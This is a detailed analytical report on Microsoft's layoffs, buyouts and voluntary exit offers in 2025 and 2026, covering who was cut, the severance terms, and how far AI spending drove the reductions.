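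Singh reports that Microsoft paid no severance to some employees dismissed for poor performance and would not rehire them for two years. The staff it laid off that summer did receive severance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the packages as more generous than the industry norm but gave no amounts.

Microsoft also introduced stricter rules for employees it considered underperformers. They faced either a performance improvement plan (a formal period in which to meet set goals) or a "voluntary separation". The separation resembles a buyout, except that a manager had already judged the employee's work to be poor.

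Microsoft had dismissed 2,000 people for performance a few months before the later layoffs, so other employers had some reason to wonder why a former employee had been let go. In GeekWire's *Microsoft President Brad Smith on AI investments, job cuts and the uncertain*, Smith said that business needs had driven those layoffs, and that he wanted employers to know this when a former Microsoft employee applied for a job.

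### May and June: fewer managers and many engineers

Microsoft said its aim in May was to remove layers of management. Hood had told investors in April that the company was "reducing layers with fewer managers". Halverson's *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?* describes internal memos with plans to give each remaining manager more people to supervise. Nadella had also wanted this in 2014.

Microsoft's layoff notices in Washington State allow a partial check on that aim because they listed the occupations of the people losing their jobs. TechRadar's *Programmers bore the brunt of Microsoft’s layoffs in its home state* gives the May breakdown, and GeekWire (2025) obtained the one for June.

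| Occupation | May | Share of May total | June | Share of June total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 817 | 41% | 67 | 22% |
| Product management | 373 | 19% | 39 | 13% |
| Technical program management | 218 | 11% | 35 | 11% |
| Business program management | 55 | 3% | 22 | 7% |
| All occupations, including others | 1,985 | 100% | 305 | 100% |

Microsoft classified fewer than 17 percent of the people in the May notice, or at most about 340, as managers. *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise* (Ford and Day, 2025) found about the same proportion of managers in the company's whole workforce at the end of 2023. If the proportion was similar in Washington, managers there were no more likely to lose their jobs than other employees.

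Most of the product managers and program managers on the list supervised nobody, though the job titles in the table can suggest otherwise. A product manager helps decide what a product should do, and a program manager coordinates the work of building it. Of the roughly 349 people with program management in their titles, Microsoft classified only about 16 percent as managers.

The Washington figures show that the May round was not mainly a layoff of managers, but Microsoft may still have removed layers of management. It could have cut more managers in other places, or moved some managers back into engineering jobs with no direct reports, a change that a layoff notice would not record.

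Microsoft specifically targeted product managers, at least in part of the Windows group. An executive there told staff that each product manager would work with more developers and have "significantly larger scope". The same number of developers would therefore need fewer product managers.

The 817 software engineers attracted the most attention, partly because many staff had expected engineers to be safe. They were the largest group, at 41 percent, but this doesn't show that they faced a higher risk than their colleagues. Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington, so engineers may have made up a similar share of its staff there. Worldwide, about 35 percent of its employees worked in product research and development in June 2025. The notices don't include the number of engineers Microsoft employed in the state, which is needed to calculate their risk.

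The smaller June round cut a wider mix of jobs, including 30 product marketers and 22 lawyers. Microsoft had cut no legal jobs in Washington in May. The June round affected mid-level employees without management duties most.

These counts cover only Washington, which accounted for about a third of the May cuts, so the mix of occupations among the other 4,000 or so people could be quite different.

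One engineer's account suggests that some of the leaders who announced the layoffs had little influence over who was chosen. She had worked at Microsoft for a year and a half when she was invited to an 11 a.m. call with about 150 others and learned that she was losing her job. The organisers had hidden participants' names, muted their microphones and turned off the chat. The leader who spoke cried, and the engineer told Halverson that leaders "didn't even have a say in who was let go".

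She may not have known how Microsoft made the decision, and more senior executives evidently had a say. Scott Guthrie, who ran the cloud and AI group, told his staff he had spent months moving people into priority areas to reduce the number of cuts. Smith disputed reports of impersonal notices and said Microsoft delivered the news face to face whenever possible, which doesn't rule out a call like the engineer's.

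GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, also stopped hiring until the fiscal year ended on 30 June. It would not replace people who left during the freeze, so resignations reduced its staff further without adding to the layoff count.

### July: sales and Xbox

Microsoft began its largest round of the year on the second day of fiscal 2026. A spokesperson again cited the goal of reducing management layers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs* (2025), but this round focused more on particular businesses. Sales and gaming were among the main areas cut, whereas the May layoffs in Washington had included relatively few sales or marketing jobs.

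Phil Spencer told gaming staff that Microsoft would "end or decrease work in certain areas of the business", according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Plans to Slash 9,000 Jobs to ‘Increase Agility and Effectiveness’*. The cuts reached King, which makes *Candy Crush*, and ZeniMax, the parent company of Bethesda. When a company stops work on a game, an employee's risk of being laid off depends largely on which game she was assigned to, much as a phone engineer's prospects in 2014 depended on whether she worked in Oulu or Tampere.

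As in 2014, part of the workforce had come through acquisitions. Microsoft had bought the games publisher Activision Blizzard for $75.4 billion in 2023 and, before that, ZeniMax for $7.5 billion. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told O'Brien that Microsoft had hired too many people over the years and was now cutting costs in Xbox and older businesses.

The location of the cuts supports the view that this round had different targets. Microsoft cut 830 jobs in Washington, equal to about 1.5 percent of its Seattle-region workforce of about 54,000, while it cut just under 4 percent of its workforce worldwide. GeekWire calculated that the state accounted for only 9 percent of the round. Microsoft did not say how many of the 9,000 jobs were in sales or gaming, and the cuts also affected many other teams.

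### AI and the reasons for the cuts

Microsoft made these cuts while its revenue and profit were growing. For the fiscal year that ended on 30 June, Microsoft (2025) reported revenue of $281.7 billion, up 15 percent, and net income of $101.8 billion, up 16 percent. It also made a record capital investment, estimated at $80 billion, chiefly to expand the data centres that train and run AI models. The explanation for the 2023 layoffs, that customers were spending cautiously and sales growth had slowed, no longer applied.

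Critics of the layoffs said that AI tools were already doing the work of the people Microsoft was cutting, and that the company was saving on staff because it was spending so much on AI.

Much of the support for the first idea came from executives' own statements. In April, two weeks before the May layoffs, Nadella said that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. In July, about a week after that month's layoffs began, chief commercial officer Judson Althoff told employees that AI generated 35 percent of new code, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Executive Says Using AI Has Saved $500 Million in Productivity Costs*. He also said AI had saved more than $500 million in call centres the year before, according to a person familiar with his remarks cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025).

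Smith said AI efficiency was "not a predominant factor" in the cuts and pointed to changing business priorities, market conditions and the need to move resources into growing areas. Microsoft's spokespeople said little beyond a stock sentence about "organizational changes" for a "dynamic marketplace".

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence on this point. Engineers also design, test and repair software, so a company whose AI writes 30 percent of its code does not necessarily need 30 percent fewer engineers. It may build more software with the same people. The cuts also fell on product managers, lawyers, sales staff and game studios, and Ford and Day's source said some of the people cut were working on AI projects. Althoff's call-centre savings are better evidence that AI was cutting the cost of some work, but they don't show whether Microsoft saved the money by reducing its own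 staff or by paying suppliers less.

The case that AI contributed to the layoffs through spending is much stronger, because Smith accepted that link. He told GeekWire that rising capital spending had put pressure on Microsoft to hold down operating costs, which in technology companies are "more about the number of employees than anything else". An opinion article, *Yes, AI is to Blame for the Microsoft Layoffs*, treats this as an admission that AI was behind the cuts. It also argues that the word "predominant" implies efficiency gains played some part.

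As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 15,000 jobs cost Microsoft $200,000 a year in pay and benefits. Cutting them would save $3 billion a year, less than 4 percent of $80 billion, so the layoffs could not have paid for the data centres. But in its accounts, a company spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over the years it expects to use them. Over eight years, $80 billion would add $10 billion a year to Microsoft's costs, and the savings on staff would offset about 30 percent of that. The cuts could therefore help considerably to protect profit margins, although continued hiring would reduce the saving.

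Staffing figures also fit Smith's account of moving resources. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft's operations staff grew by 3,000 while product research and development, sales and marketing, and administration each shrank by 1,000, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft cut product R&D jobs, added operations roles over the past year* (2025). Operations includes product support and consulting as well as running data centres, so not all of the growth came from AI.

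The best-supported explanation for 2025 is that heavy spending on AI made Microsoft more willing to cut staff, and that it chose many of the jobs for other reasons, such as slow growth in parts of the business. Some jobs may have gone because AI tools had made a team more productive, but Microsoft published nothing that would show how many. That possibility became harder to dismiss over the following year, when product research and development lost another 3,000 jobs while revenue grew by 18 percent, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft product R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows* (2026). By then, coding tools were a standard part of how Microsoft built software.

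### Nadella's memo and the reaction inside Microsoft

In May, Microsoft sent no companywide announcement like Nadella's memo of January 2023. Heads of individual groups answered questions in chat channels and at meetings. Nadella addressed the layoffs at length on 24 July, three weeks after the largest round, in a message to all staff that Microsoft also published.

Nadella wrote in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025) that the job cuts had been "weighing heavily" on him, and he thanked the people who had left. He acknowledged that Microsoft had laid people off while it was "thriving" by every objective measure and investing more than ever, a contradiction many employees had noticed. He called this "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value", by which he seems to have meant that past success doesn't protect a technology company. He told employees that they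 would have to go through "unlearning" and "learning", and that the transformation "might feel messy at times".

This describes the contradiction more than it explains it. Nadella did not say how many jobs Microsoft had cut, how it had chosen them or whether the cost of data centres had played a part, although Smith had already conceded that it had. Lichtenberg (2025) pointed out in *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI* that Nadella also did not rule out further layoffs.

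Nadella also wrote that overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". The annual filing a few days later supported this, listing 228,000 employees on 30 June, the same as a year earlier. But that count was taken before the July round. It may also include many of the 1,985 people in Washington who received notice in May, since they kept their jobs until 12 July, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft will cut nearly 2000 jobs in Washington state as part of*. Steady headcount also meant that Microsoft had been hiring other people while it cut jobs.

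Some employees were already angry before the memo. On 18 July James McCaffrey, a former senior research engineer, published a blog post that circulated widely among current and former staff. He cited friends at the company and wrote that it had become "a shameful company with little-to-no internal integrity". GeekWire (2025) described reports of a culture of fear and of growing pressure to perform. Some long-serving employees worried about a return to the "old Microsoft" of internal rivalry and job insecurity that Nadella had spent a decade trying to change.

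Smith's comments that month were unlikely to reassure them. He called people "our greatest asset" but added that success would require employees to work "harder or smarter, or ideally both" on some days. He spoke after Microsoft launched a $4 billion programme to help people outside the company adapt to AI. When asked about long-serving employees who had just lost their jobs, he defended the programme as an investment in the future and said he was not arguing that it should make anyone feel better.

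Most of this evidence comes from former employees, unnamed staff and people willing to talk to reporters, who may be unhappier than their colleagues. It can't show how common such views were among more than 200,000 people. Research on morale after layoffs examines that question more systematically. Senior management had to answer the complaint directly at an online staff meeting on 11 September, when an employee asked about a perceived lack of empathy in the company's culture and what executives were doing to rebuild trust. By then Microsoft had also told staff to return to the office for part of the week. Nadella said he appreciated the question and promised that "we will do better", according to Newsio's *‘We will do better.’ Microsoft CEO Nadella admits company has to rebuild* (2025).

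## Spring and summer 2026: a retirement offer, then 4,800 layoffs

On 23 April 2026 Coleman announced Microsoft's next reduction, a buyout called the Voluntary Retirement Program, in a memo to staff. It was the first offer of its kind in the company's 51 years, according to HRD's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. Coleman wrote that she hoped eligible employees could "take that next step on their own terms". On the same day Meta told employees it would lay off about 8,000 of them, a tenth of its workforce. Wagner and Ford (2026), in *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending*, described both plans as ways to offset the cost of AI.

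In her memo, she also changed how Microsoft rewards employees who stay. Managers no longer had to tie an employee's stock award to the size of the cash bonus, which gave them more room to favour high performers.

### Age plus service of at least 70

An employee had to meet four conditions:

- She worked in the United States.
- Her age and her years at Microsoft added up to at least 70.
- She was at level 67 or below, which includes senior directors.
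- She was not on a sales incentive plan, under which part of a salesperson's pay depends on sales.

HRD gives the example of a 52-year-old with 18 years of service, whose total is exactly 70. A 51-year-old colleague who joined on the same day has a total of 69 and does not qualify. He would reach 70 at his next birthday or work anniversary, but Microsoft described the programme as a one-time offer. The hypothetical Windows engineer, with a total of 50, would need another ten years, because the total rises by two each year.

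"Retirement" is a loose term for what participants were doing. Someone who joined Microsoft at 22 and stayed would reach 70 in combined age and years of service at 46, while someone who joined at 40 would reach it at 55. Nothing in the terms appeared to stop a participant from taking another job, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package*. Microsoft had also said in 2022 that it would stop enforcing noncompete clauses against most of its US staff, so a 46-year-old could take the money in July and join a competitor.

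Eligible employees and their managers received the details on 7 May. Quartz (2026) and others reported a 30-day window for the decision, but Avier's *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026), which is based on the package documents, shows that the process had several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Employees receive the terms |
| 8 June | Last day to choose to take part |
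| 22 June | Last day to sign the separation agreement |
| 29 June | Last day to withdraw a signature |
| 1 July | Last day of work |
| 2 July | Employment formally ends |

These dates fit the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a US law that HRD expected employment lawyers to watch. When an employer asks a group of workers aged 40 or over to give up age-discrimination claims, the law gives them at least 45 days to consider the agreement and seven days to revoke it. Employees had 46 days between receiving the terms and the deadline for signing, and then another week. The 8 June deadline was only for the first decision, and employees who changed their minds after it could still decline to sign.

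### Cash, health cover and stock

Only the cash payment depended on level. Halverson took the formula from an internal Microsoft site (*Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare*).

| | Level 64 and below | Levels 65 to 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay for every six months of service | One week | Two weeks |
| Minimum and maximum | 8 and 39 weeks | 8 and 39 weeks |
| Service needed to reach the maximum | 19.5 years | 10 years |
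| Payment after 10 years | 20 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Payment after 18 years | 36 weeks | 39 weeks |

The difference between levels was therefore largest for people who had joined Microsoft late in their careers. A 60-year-old with ten years of service received almost twice as many weeks of pay at level 65 as at level 64. For the 52-year-old with 18 years, the gap was only three weeks. Microsoft paid this money as a lump sum within 30 days of the separation date.

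Participants could keep group health coverage for up to five years, but Microsoft paid for only the first. Under a US law known as COBRA, departing employees can usually stay on their employer's health plan for 18 months if they pay the premiums themselves. Microsoft covered the first twelve months of premiums, and participants paid for the remaining six. They could then keep the coverage at the same rates for another 42 months, until July 2031.

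That access was still valuable to people too young for Medicare, the public insurance that most Americans can join at 65. The 52-year-old could stay on the Microsoft plan until she was 57. A 63-year-old would normally lose it after about two years, because the extended coverage ended once a participant qualified for Medicare.

The stock terms depended on age and length of service. For most participants, shares continued to vest for six months after they left. GeekWire reported that the period was 12 months for people with at least 24 years at the company.

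A third group could keep more of their stock. Under a standing Microsoft rule, when employees leave at 55 or older with at least 15 years of service, or at 65 or older, most of their stock awards that are more than a year old continue to vest on the original schedule. The retirement programme extended this treatment to people within a year of meeting the rule. A 54-year-old with 14 years of service could not use the extension, because her age and service added up to only 68, too low for the programme, but a 54-year-old with 16 years could. If the second employee had 300 eligible shares due to vest evenly over three years, she would keep all 300, compared with 50 under the ordinary six-month term.

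Employees who already met the 55-and-15 rule gained less from this part of the offer, since they could apparently have kept the same stock by retiring without it. For them, the programme mainly added cash and health cover.

Avier judged the offer more generous than Microsoft's standard layoff package, which has typically paid health premiums for up to six months, with no extended cover. The severance formula was similar, at least for levels 65 to 67. Laid-off employees also often stay on the payroll for a period without working, which Avier says reduces their net severance.

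### Between 2,600 and 3,000 retirements

Coleman told GeekWire (2026) that about 30 percent of the roughly 8,750 eligible employees had accepted, which would be about 2,600 people. In her 6 July memo, she wrote that "more than 30%" had accepted. Millward puts the number at around 3,000, which would be 34 percent of 8,750.

These figures are compatible because the 8,750 is an estimate based on about 7 percent of US staff. If the exact share was 7.5 percent, the pool was about 9,400 people, and 3,000 acceptances would be 32 percent of it. Millward may also have rounded up. In the same article, he projects 18,000 departures from the October offer by assuming a similar rate, and 18,000 is exactly 30 percent of 60,000. The best available estimate is therefore between 2,600 and 3,000 acceptances, probably nearer the lower figure, or a little over 2 percent of Microsoft's US workforce.

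None of these people had left when Microsoft did its annual employee count on 30 June. The company's US headcount had already fallen from 125,000 to 121,000 over the year, according to its July annual report, so that decline came from other departures and changes in hiring. The retirements will appear in the figure for June 2027.

Coleman said the take-up was in line with the company's expectations. Microsoft had called the programme a one-time offer, but in July she told GeekWire that the company was exploring voluntary exits that employees might opt into every year or at any time. The much larger October offer followed less than four months later.

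### A $900 million forecast

Hood told investors on 29 April that the programme would cost roughly $900 million in the quarter to 30 June. The forecast consisted of $350 million in cost of revenue and $550 million in operating expenses (Microsoft, 2026). Cost of revenue covers delivering products and services, including product support and running data centres. Microsoft therefore expected a substantial share of the cost to come from employees who do this work, as well as from its engineers and office staff.

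Microsoft reported "lower-than-expected expenses" for the programme in its results of 29 July, and Hood used the same words in her prepared remarks that day (Microsoft, 2026). The results gave no dollar figure, and the annual report's explanation of the year's operating expenses does not mention the programme. The final cost is therefore known only to be below about $900 million.

The published results aren't detailed enough to work out the saving on retirements. Microsoft said that unplanned items had added 27 cents to earnings per share, or about $2 billion after tax. These items included a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in the AI company Anthropic, worth about $2.6 billion after tax at a rate of 19 percent. Severance and write-downs at Xbox reduced earnings. If there were no other large items, the Xbox charges must have exceeded the saving on retirements by roughly $700 million before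 tax. For example, the saving could have been $100 million with Xbox charges of $800 million, or $400 million with charges of $1.1 billion.

It is also unclear why the forecast was too high. If about 2,600 people left, the forecast $900 million would have been more than $340,000 each, over four times the average severance in the January 2023 layoffs. An employee on an assumed salary of $200,000 would receive at most $150,000 in cash under the formula, so the forecast must have included a lot of stock and health cover or allowed for many more participants. If half the eligible pool had accepted, it would have been about $206,000 each.

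Coleman said take-up met expectations, which suggests Microsoft had not predicted that many more people would accept. Those who accepted may instead have cost less than the average eligible employee because they had lower salaries or less unvested stock. Hood's forecast may also have been cautious, since she gave it eight days before employees saw the terms. Forecasting severance had been easier in 2014, when Microsoft decided how many jobs to cut.

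### The layoffs of 6 July

Four days after the retirees' employment ended, Coleman told staff that Microsoft was eliminating around 4,800 roles, or about 2.1 percent of its workforce, mostly in its commercial business and Xbox. The percentage appears to be based on Microsoft's June 2025 headcount of 228,000, the latest annual figure it had published.

Xbox accounted for about 1,600 of the jobs cut. Microsoft expected further cuts to bring the division's total to roughly 3,200 by the end of fiscal 2027, or about 20 percent of its staff. This implies that Xbox had around 16,000 employees and lost a tenth of them in July. The other 3,200 jobs cut in July came from a workforce of more than 200,000. Xbox employees were therefore about six times as likely to be laid off that day as other Microsoft employees, though the risk also varied widely outside Xbox.

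The division's chief executive, Asha Sharma, called the restructuring the biggest in Xbox history. She wrote that the division's profit margins were far below those of comparable businesses and that its studios were losing 64 cents for every dollar invested. Sharma planned to limit management to five layers, and three where possible, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Restructures Workforce* (2026). Spending on outside suppliers would fall by half.

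Microsoft was also moving four game studios to new management outside the company. Coleman listed this among the ways Microsoft was trying to limit job cuts, because it would preserve the studios' games and current projects. The studios' staff would leave Microsoft without being laid off. She did not say how many people would leave this way, so total departures from Xbox may be well above the layoff figure.

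A week before the cuts in its commercial business, Microsoft launched the Microsoft Frontier Company, a $2.5 billion effort to place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers to help them use AI. Microsoft wanted fewer traditional sales and consulting roles and more technical staff working directly with customers, so consultants could lose their jobs even though demand for its products was growing quickly.

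Microsoft notified Washington State, where it is headquartered, of 605 job cuts, compared with about 3,200 in 2025. Those affected included software engineers, product managers, sales strategists and game designers, and ranged from mid-level staff to senior managers.

Coleman presented layoffs as a last resort and cited more than 4,000 moves into new roles. Those moves don't represent 4,000 avoided layoffs, because a company of this size would transfer some people between teams in any year. She did not say how many of the people who moved had been in jobs that Microsoft was about to cut.

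### Coleman's statement about AI

Coleman told staff that the eliminated roles were "not being replaced by AI". She also acknowledged that AI could now automate some everyday tasks and was changing how people worked.

Her statement means only that Microsoft was not replacing these 4,800 jobs with software, which is plausible for a game studio that was losing money. It doesn't rule out that AI affected the decision in other ways. AI clearly did in the commercial business, where Microsoft was replacing some sales and consulting roles with engineers who install AI systems. Those new jobs would often go to people with different skills.

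Smith had acknowledged in 2025 that capital spending put pressure on staffing. In April 2026, Hood forecast capital investment of about $190 billion for the year. Investors were pressing Microsoft, whose share price had fallen 30 percent in nine months, to hold down its other costs.

Smith also told GeekWire in July that software developers now spent less of their time coding, while work such as product management, software design and helping customers was growing. This makes it harder to separate jobs replaced by AI from jobs cut for other reasons. If AI tools let eight engineers do the work of ten, a manager may cut two jobs and describe this as a reorganisation, and no AI system will have taken over either role. Microsoft has not published figures showing how often this happened.

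### Whether the retirements spared jobs

Several news reports credited the retirement programme with making the July layoff smaller. *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* (Barth, 2026) notes that Business Insider reported this around the time of the announcement. GeekWire reported it after interviewing Coleman and Smith, and said top executives had argued more broadly that retirements and redeployment kept the cuts down. Millward later repeated the point, citing GeekWire. The claim therefore seems to rest mainly on what people at Microsoft told reporters. Neither these reports nor Coleman's memo gives a number of jobs saved.

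The timing makes the claim plausible. The last day for participants to withdraw was 29 June, a week before the layoffs, so Microsoft knew how many people were retiring and which teams they were leaving. A manager who had to cut five jobs and had two retirements could lay off three people instead of five. Retirements on other teams could also create vacancies for people whose jobs were ending.

If each of the 2,600 to 3,000 retirements spared at most one job, the July 2026 layoff would have been at most about 7,400 to 7,800 jobs without the programme. That is still fewer than the 9,000 cut in July 2025, so retirements alone can't explain the whole difference between the two summers.

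The real effect was probably smaller, partly because the retirements and the layoffs were in different places. Microsoft offered retirement only in the United States and excluded staff on sales incentive plans, but it cut jobs worldwide and concentrated the cuts in Xbox and the commercial business, which includes sales. If a Windows engineer in Redmond retires, that does little to protect a game designer's job in Europe unless Microsoft is working towards a companywide target for staff costs. Eligible Xbox staff could take the offer, as could eligible commercial employees who were not on sales incentive plans, but Microsoft did not say how many people in either business accepted.

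Some participants would also have left without the offer. If 500 of the 2,600 had already planned to retire within the year, for example, the programme would only have brought their departures forward by a few months. Others may have held jobs that Microsoft then had to fill. A retirement spares a colleague's job only if Microsoft would otherwise have cut that job and can either manage without the retiree or move the colleague into the vacancy. The company has not reported how many of the retirees it replaced.

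## October 2026: the Voluntary Exit Offer

On 26 October 2026, sixteen weeks after the July layoffs, Coleman announced the Voluntary Exit Offer in a memo to staff. Microsoft also published a slightly edited version of the memo, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees*. Coleman called the offer "a time-limited, voluntary program" but gave no closing date, pay formula or number of eligible employees. Microsoft confirmed to reporters the same day that 60,000 employees were eligible. Many of the other details come from unnamed sources or outsiders.

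### Teams, levels and countries

OPB reported that the head of each Microsoft organisation decided whether its staff would receive the offer. IANS's *Microsoft offers voluntary exits to staff in India, US* (2026) quotes Coleman as saying the decision depended on each business's "priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs".

Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams, but The Verge got a partial list from unnamed sources, and Reuters got one from a single unnamed source. *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff* (Stan, 2026) repeats The Verge's list, and John repeats the Reuters list.

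| Team | Taking part? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Windows and Devices, Xbox, finance, human resources | Yes | Unnamed sources, to both The Verge and Reuters |
| CoreAI, which builds AI tools for developers | Yes | Unnamed sources, to The Verge |
| AI experiences | Yes | One unnamed source, to Reuters |
| Sales | No | Microsoft |
| Security, marketing | No | Unnamed sources, to both The Verge and Reuters |
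| Commercial business | No | One unnamed source, to Reuters |
| Quantum computing | No | Unnamed sources, to The Verge |
| Data centres | Some staff excluded | Microsoft |

The two lists agree on five participating teams, so those five are fairly credible, although the same person may have spoken to both outlets. Microsoft's own statement about marketing is narrower than the anonymous ones. A spokesperson said that "some" data centre, sales and marketing employees were not eligible, so a marketer in a participating business such as Xbox might be eligible.

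Microsoft had concentrated the July layoffs in Xbox and the commercial business. In October, it left sales staff out of the voluntary offer but included Xbox, which still expected to cut about 1,600 more jobs by June 2027. If Microsoft counts voluntary departures from Xbox towards that total, they could spare some colleagues a layoff.

The level limit is three levels higher than in the spring, but it still excludes corporate vice presidents.

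Microsoft has not said how the 60,000 people divide among the four countries. It had 121,000 employees in the United States in June. It has about 6,000 in the United Kingdom, according to a Sky News figure that Ingham cites, and about 23,000 in India, according to The New Indian Express' *Microsoft offers voluntary exit package to 60K employees* (2026). Those three countries have 150,000 employees in total, so with Canada included, the offer reached somewhat less than 40 percent of staff. Even if everyone in the UK and India was eligible, at least 31,000 of the 60,000 must work in the United States or Canada.

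### The deadlines

The dates after the emails of 26 October differ by source and probably by country.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Coleman's memo and the individual emails | Microsoft |
| 1 December | Last day to decide in India | The New Indian Express |
| First week of December | Last day to decide, with no country given | Microsoft |
| 9 December, 11:59 p.m. Pacific time | Last moment to sign the separation agreement | Avier, cited by Ingham |
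| 16 December at the latest | Last day to withdraw a signature | Avier's seven-day period, counted from 9 December |
| 31 December | Last day at Microsoft | Microsoft |

Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Announces Voluntary Exit Offer For 60,000 Eligible Employees Globally* (2026) also gives 1 December for India. Only Avier gives 9 December, and its timeline doesn't indicate whether that date applies outside the United States.

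Microsoft's "first week of December" does not quite match 9 December, perhaps because employees had to choose first and sign later, as they did in the spring, or because the October deadline moved after the first reports. Avier's date gives US employees about six and a half weeks to decide, which is nearly the same as in the spring and consistent with US law on age-discrimination claims.

An employee who signs on the last day can change her mind until 16 December and then has about two weeks left at work. Her manager may not know who is leaving until mid-December.

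### How much the offer pays

Microsoft says the package matches its standard severance, with base pay that depends on length of service and level, and health care for a fixed period. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the terms vary with each country's labour laws and that the US minimum is eight weeks' pay (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). Microsoft has not made the terms for the other three countries public.

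According to Avier, the offer in the United States is two weeks of base pay for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks. But Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, cites a Business Insider report that employees at level 64 and below get one week for every six months, while those at levels 65 to 67 get two.

The formula with two rates is more likely to be right. Microsoft said that pay depends on level as well as length of service. The two rates also match the severance in the July layoffs, which is the best guide to what Microsoft considers standard. People Matters, a human resources publication, gives the same rates for July, and *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026) gives the same maximum. Much of this reporting comes from Business Insider, so the accounts are not independent. Avier's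 single rate probably describes levels 65 to 67, the group Avier used to compare the spring programme with a standard layoff.

The next table applies both rates to an employee earning $208,000 a year, or $4,000 a week, before tax.

| Length of service | Level 64 and below | Levels 65 to 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 weeks: $32,000 | 8 weeks: $32,000 |
| 5 years | 10 weeks: $40,000 | 20 weeks: $80,000 |
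| 12 years | 24 weeks: $96,000 | 39 weeks: $156,000 |

After two years the payments are equal only because the eight-week minimum doubles the four weeks that the lower rate would give. After twelve years the higher rate would give 48 weeks, but the maximum is 39. The gap is widest at ten years, when an employee at level 64 gets 20 weeks and one at level 65 gets 39.

The hypothetical Windows engineer, at level 64 with eight years of service, would get 16 weeks' pay under the two-rate formula, half the 32 weeks that Avier's single rate gives. On a salary of $208,000, the difference is $64,000, so an employee in her position should rely on the terms in her own email rather than a published formula.

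Deutscher gives no rate for levels 68 to 70, which were outside the spring programme. Their pay may follow a separate scale.

### Stock, health cover and the bar on returning

The sources also differ on how long stock keeps vesting after an employee leaves. Avier's account gives 12 months, while Business Insider's gives a range of six to 12 months. In the spring, people with at least 24 years of service got the longer period, but no published account specifies who gets it in October.

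The difference could matter as much as the pay formula. If the engineer has 100 shares worth $500 each that vest evenly over the next year, six months of vesting gives her $25,000 and twelve months gives her $50,000. A recent hire with a large unvested grant could lose more in stock by leaving than the offer pays in cash.

The October offer falls furthest short of the spring one on health cover. Kanchwala writes in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package* that it does not include the extended access of up to five years. It provides cover for a fixed period instead, but Microsoft has not published the length. If the period is six months, as is typical of a standard layoff, a 58-year-old who wants to stop working would face a long gap before Medicare. The spring terms could have covered most of that gap.

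Avier also reports that people who accept get four months of career coaching but cannot work for Microsoft again for two years. Singh reported a bar of the same length for employees dismissed for poor performance in early 2025, although performance plays no part in this offer.

The rehiring bar matters little to employees who plan to retire or change careers, but it matters more to an engineer in the Seattle area, where Microsoft is one of the largest employers of people with her skills. The bar also makes Microsoft's comparison with standard severance incomplete. If laid-off employees face no such bar, they leave with the same money and a better chance of coming back. The bar benefits Microsoft by preventing people from collecting a payment and returning a few months later.

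### What was "new for us"

Six months after announcing an earlier buyout, the Voluntary Retirement Program, Coleman wrote in a memo, "The Voluntary Exit Offer is new for us." She also wrote that the October offer "builds on what we learned earlier this year" from that program.

The October offer was open to employees at any stage of their careers, which was new. A 28-year-old in Hyderabad with two years at the company could qualify if her team took part. The offer also covered three more countries and higher job levels, and it let each organisation opt in or out.

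In the spring Microsoft had designed a package for one group of people, but in October it offered its standard severance to people whose jobs it was not cutting. That makes the offer much easier to repeat, because Microsoft doesn't need to design a new package or justify special generosity each time.

Coleman's next sentence, "We'll learn from it", suggests a trial. This fits her remarks to GeekWire in July about making voluntary exits a regular option. In her July memo, she had also promised to work on "alternative solutions to job eliminations". *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option* (Malinga, 2026) similarly describes the October offer as a way for business units to adjust staffing without relying only on compulsory redundancies.

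Coleman did not commit Microsoft to repeating the offer and said there was "no one-size-fits-all approach" for every team or employee. So an employee deciding in December can't count on another offer next year.

### The cost of the offer

Microsoft published its results for the quarter to 30 September two days after the memo. Hood had forecast the charge for the retirement programme when the company reported results in April, but Ingham's account of 2 December gives no charge for the October offer.

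Microsoft will probably report any charge in its results for the quarter to 31 December. Under US accounting rules, a company normally records the cost of a voluntary offer once employees have accepted it and the company can estimate the amount. Nobody could have accepted before 26 October, so the cost does not belong in the September quarter.

If Microsoft is right to expect fewer than 3,000 acceptances, the offer will probably cost much less than the $900 million forecast for the spring programme. For example, giving 3,000 people an average of 20 weeks' pay at $4,000 a week would cost $240 million in cash, plus the cost of stock and health cover.

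### $115.9 billion for property and equipment

Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose 79 percent, from $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025 to $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Much of it pays for data centres and the chips and other equipment inside them. Over the same year the company's headcount fell by 2 percent.

Other figures in news reports are higher because they measure something broader or cover a different period. Herrera gives $145.3 billion for Microsoft's total capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, which includes some buildings and equipment on long leases as well as outright purchases. For 2026, Millward reports a forecast of $175 billion, down from the $190 billion Hood gave in April. Spending was still rising in the autumn, and Hood expected it to exceed $50 billion in the quarter to 31 December, compared with $41 billion in the quarter to June.

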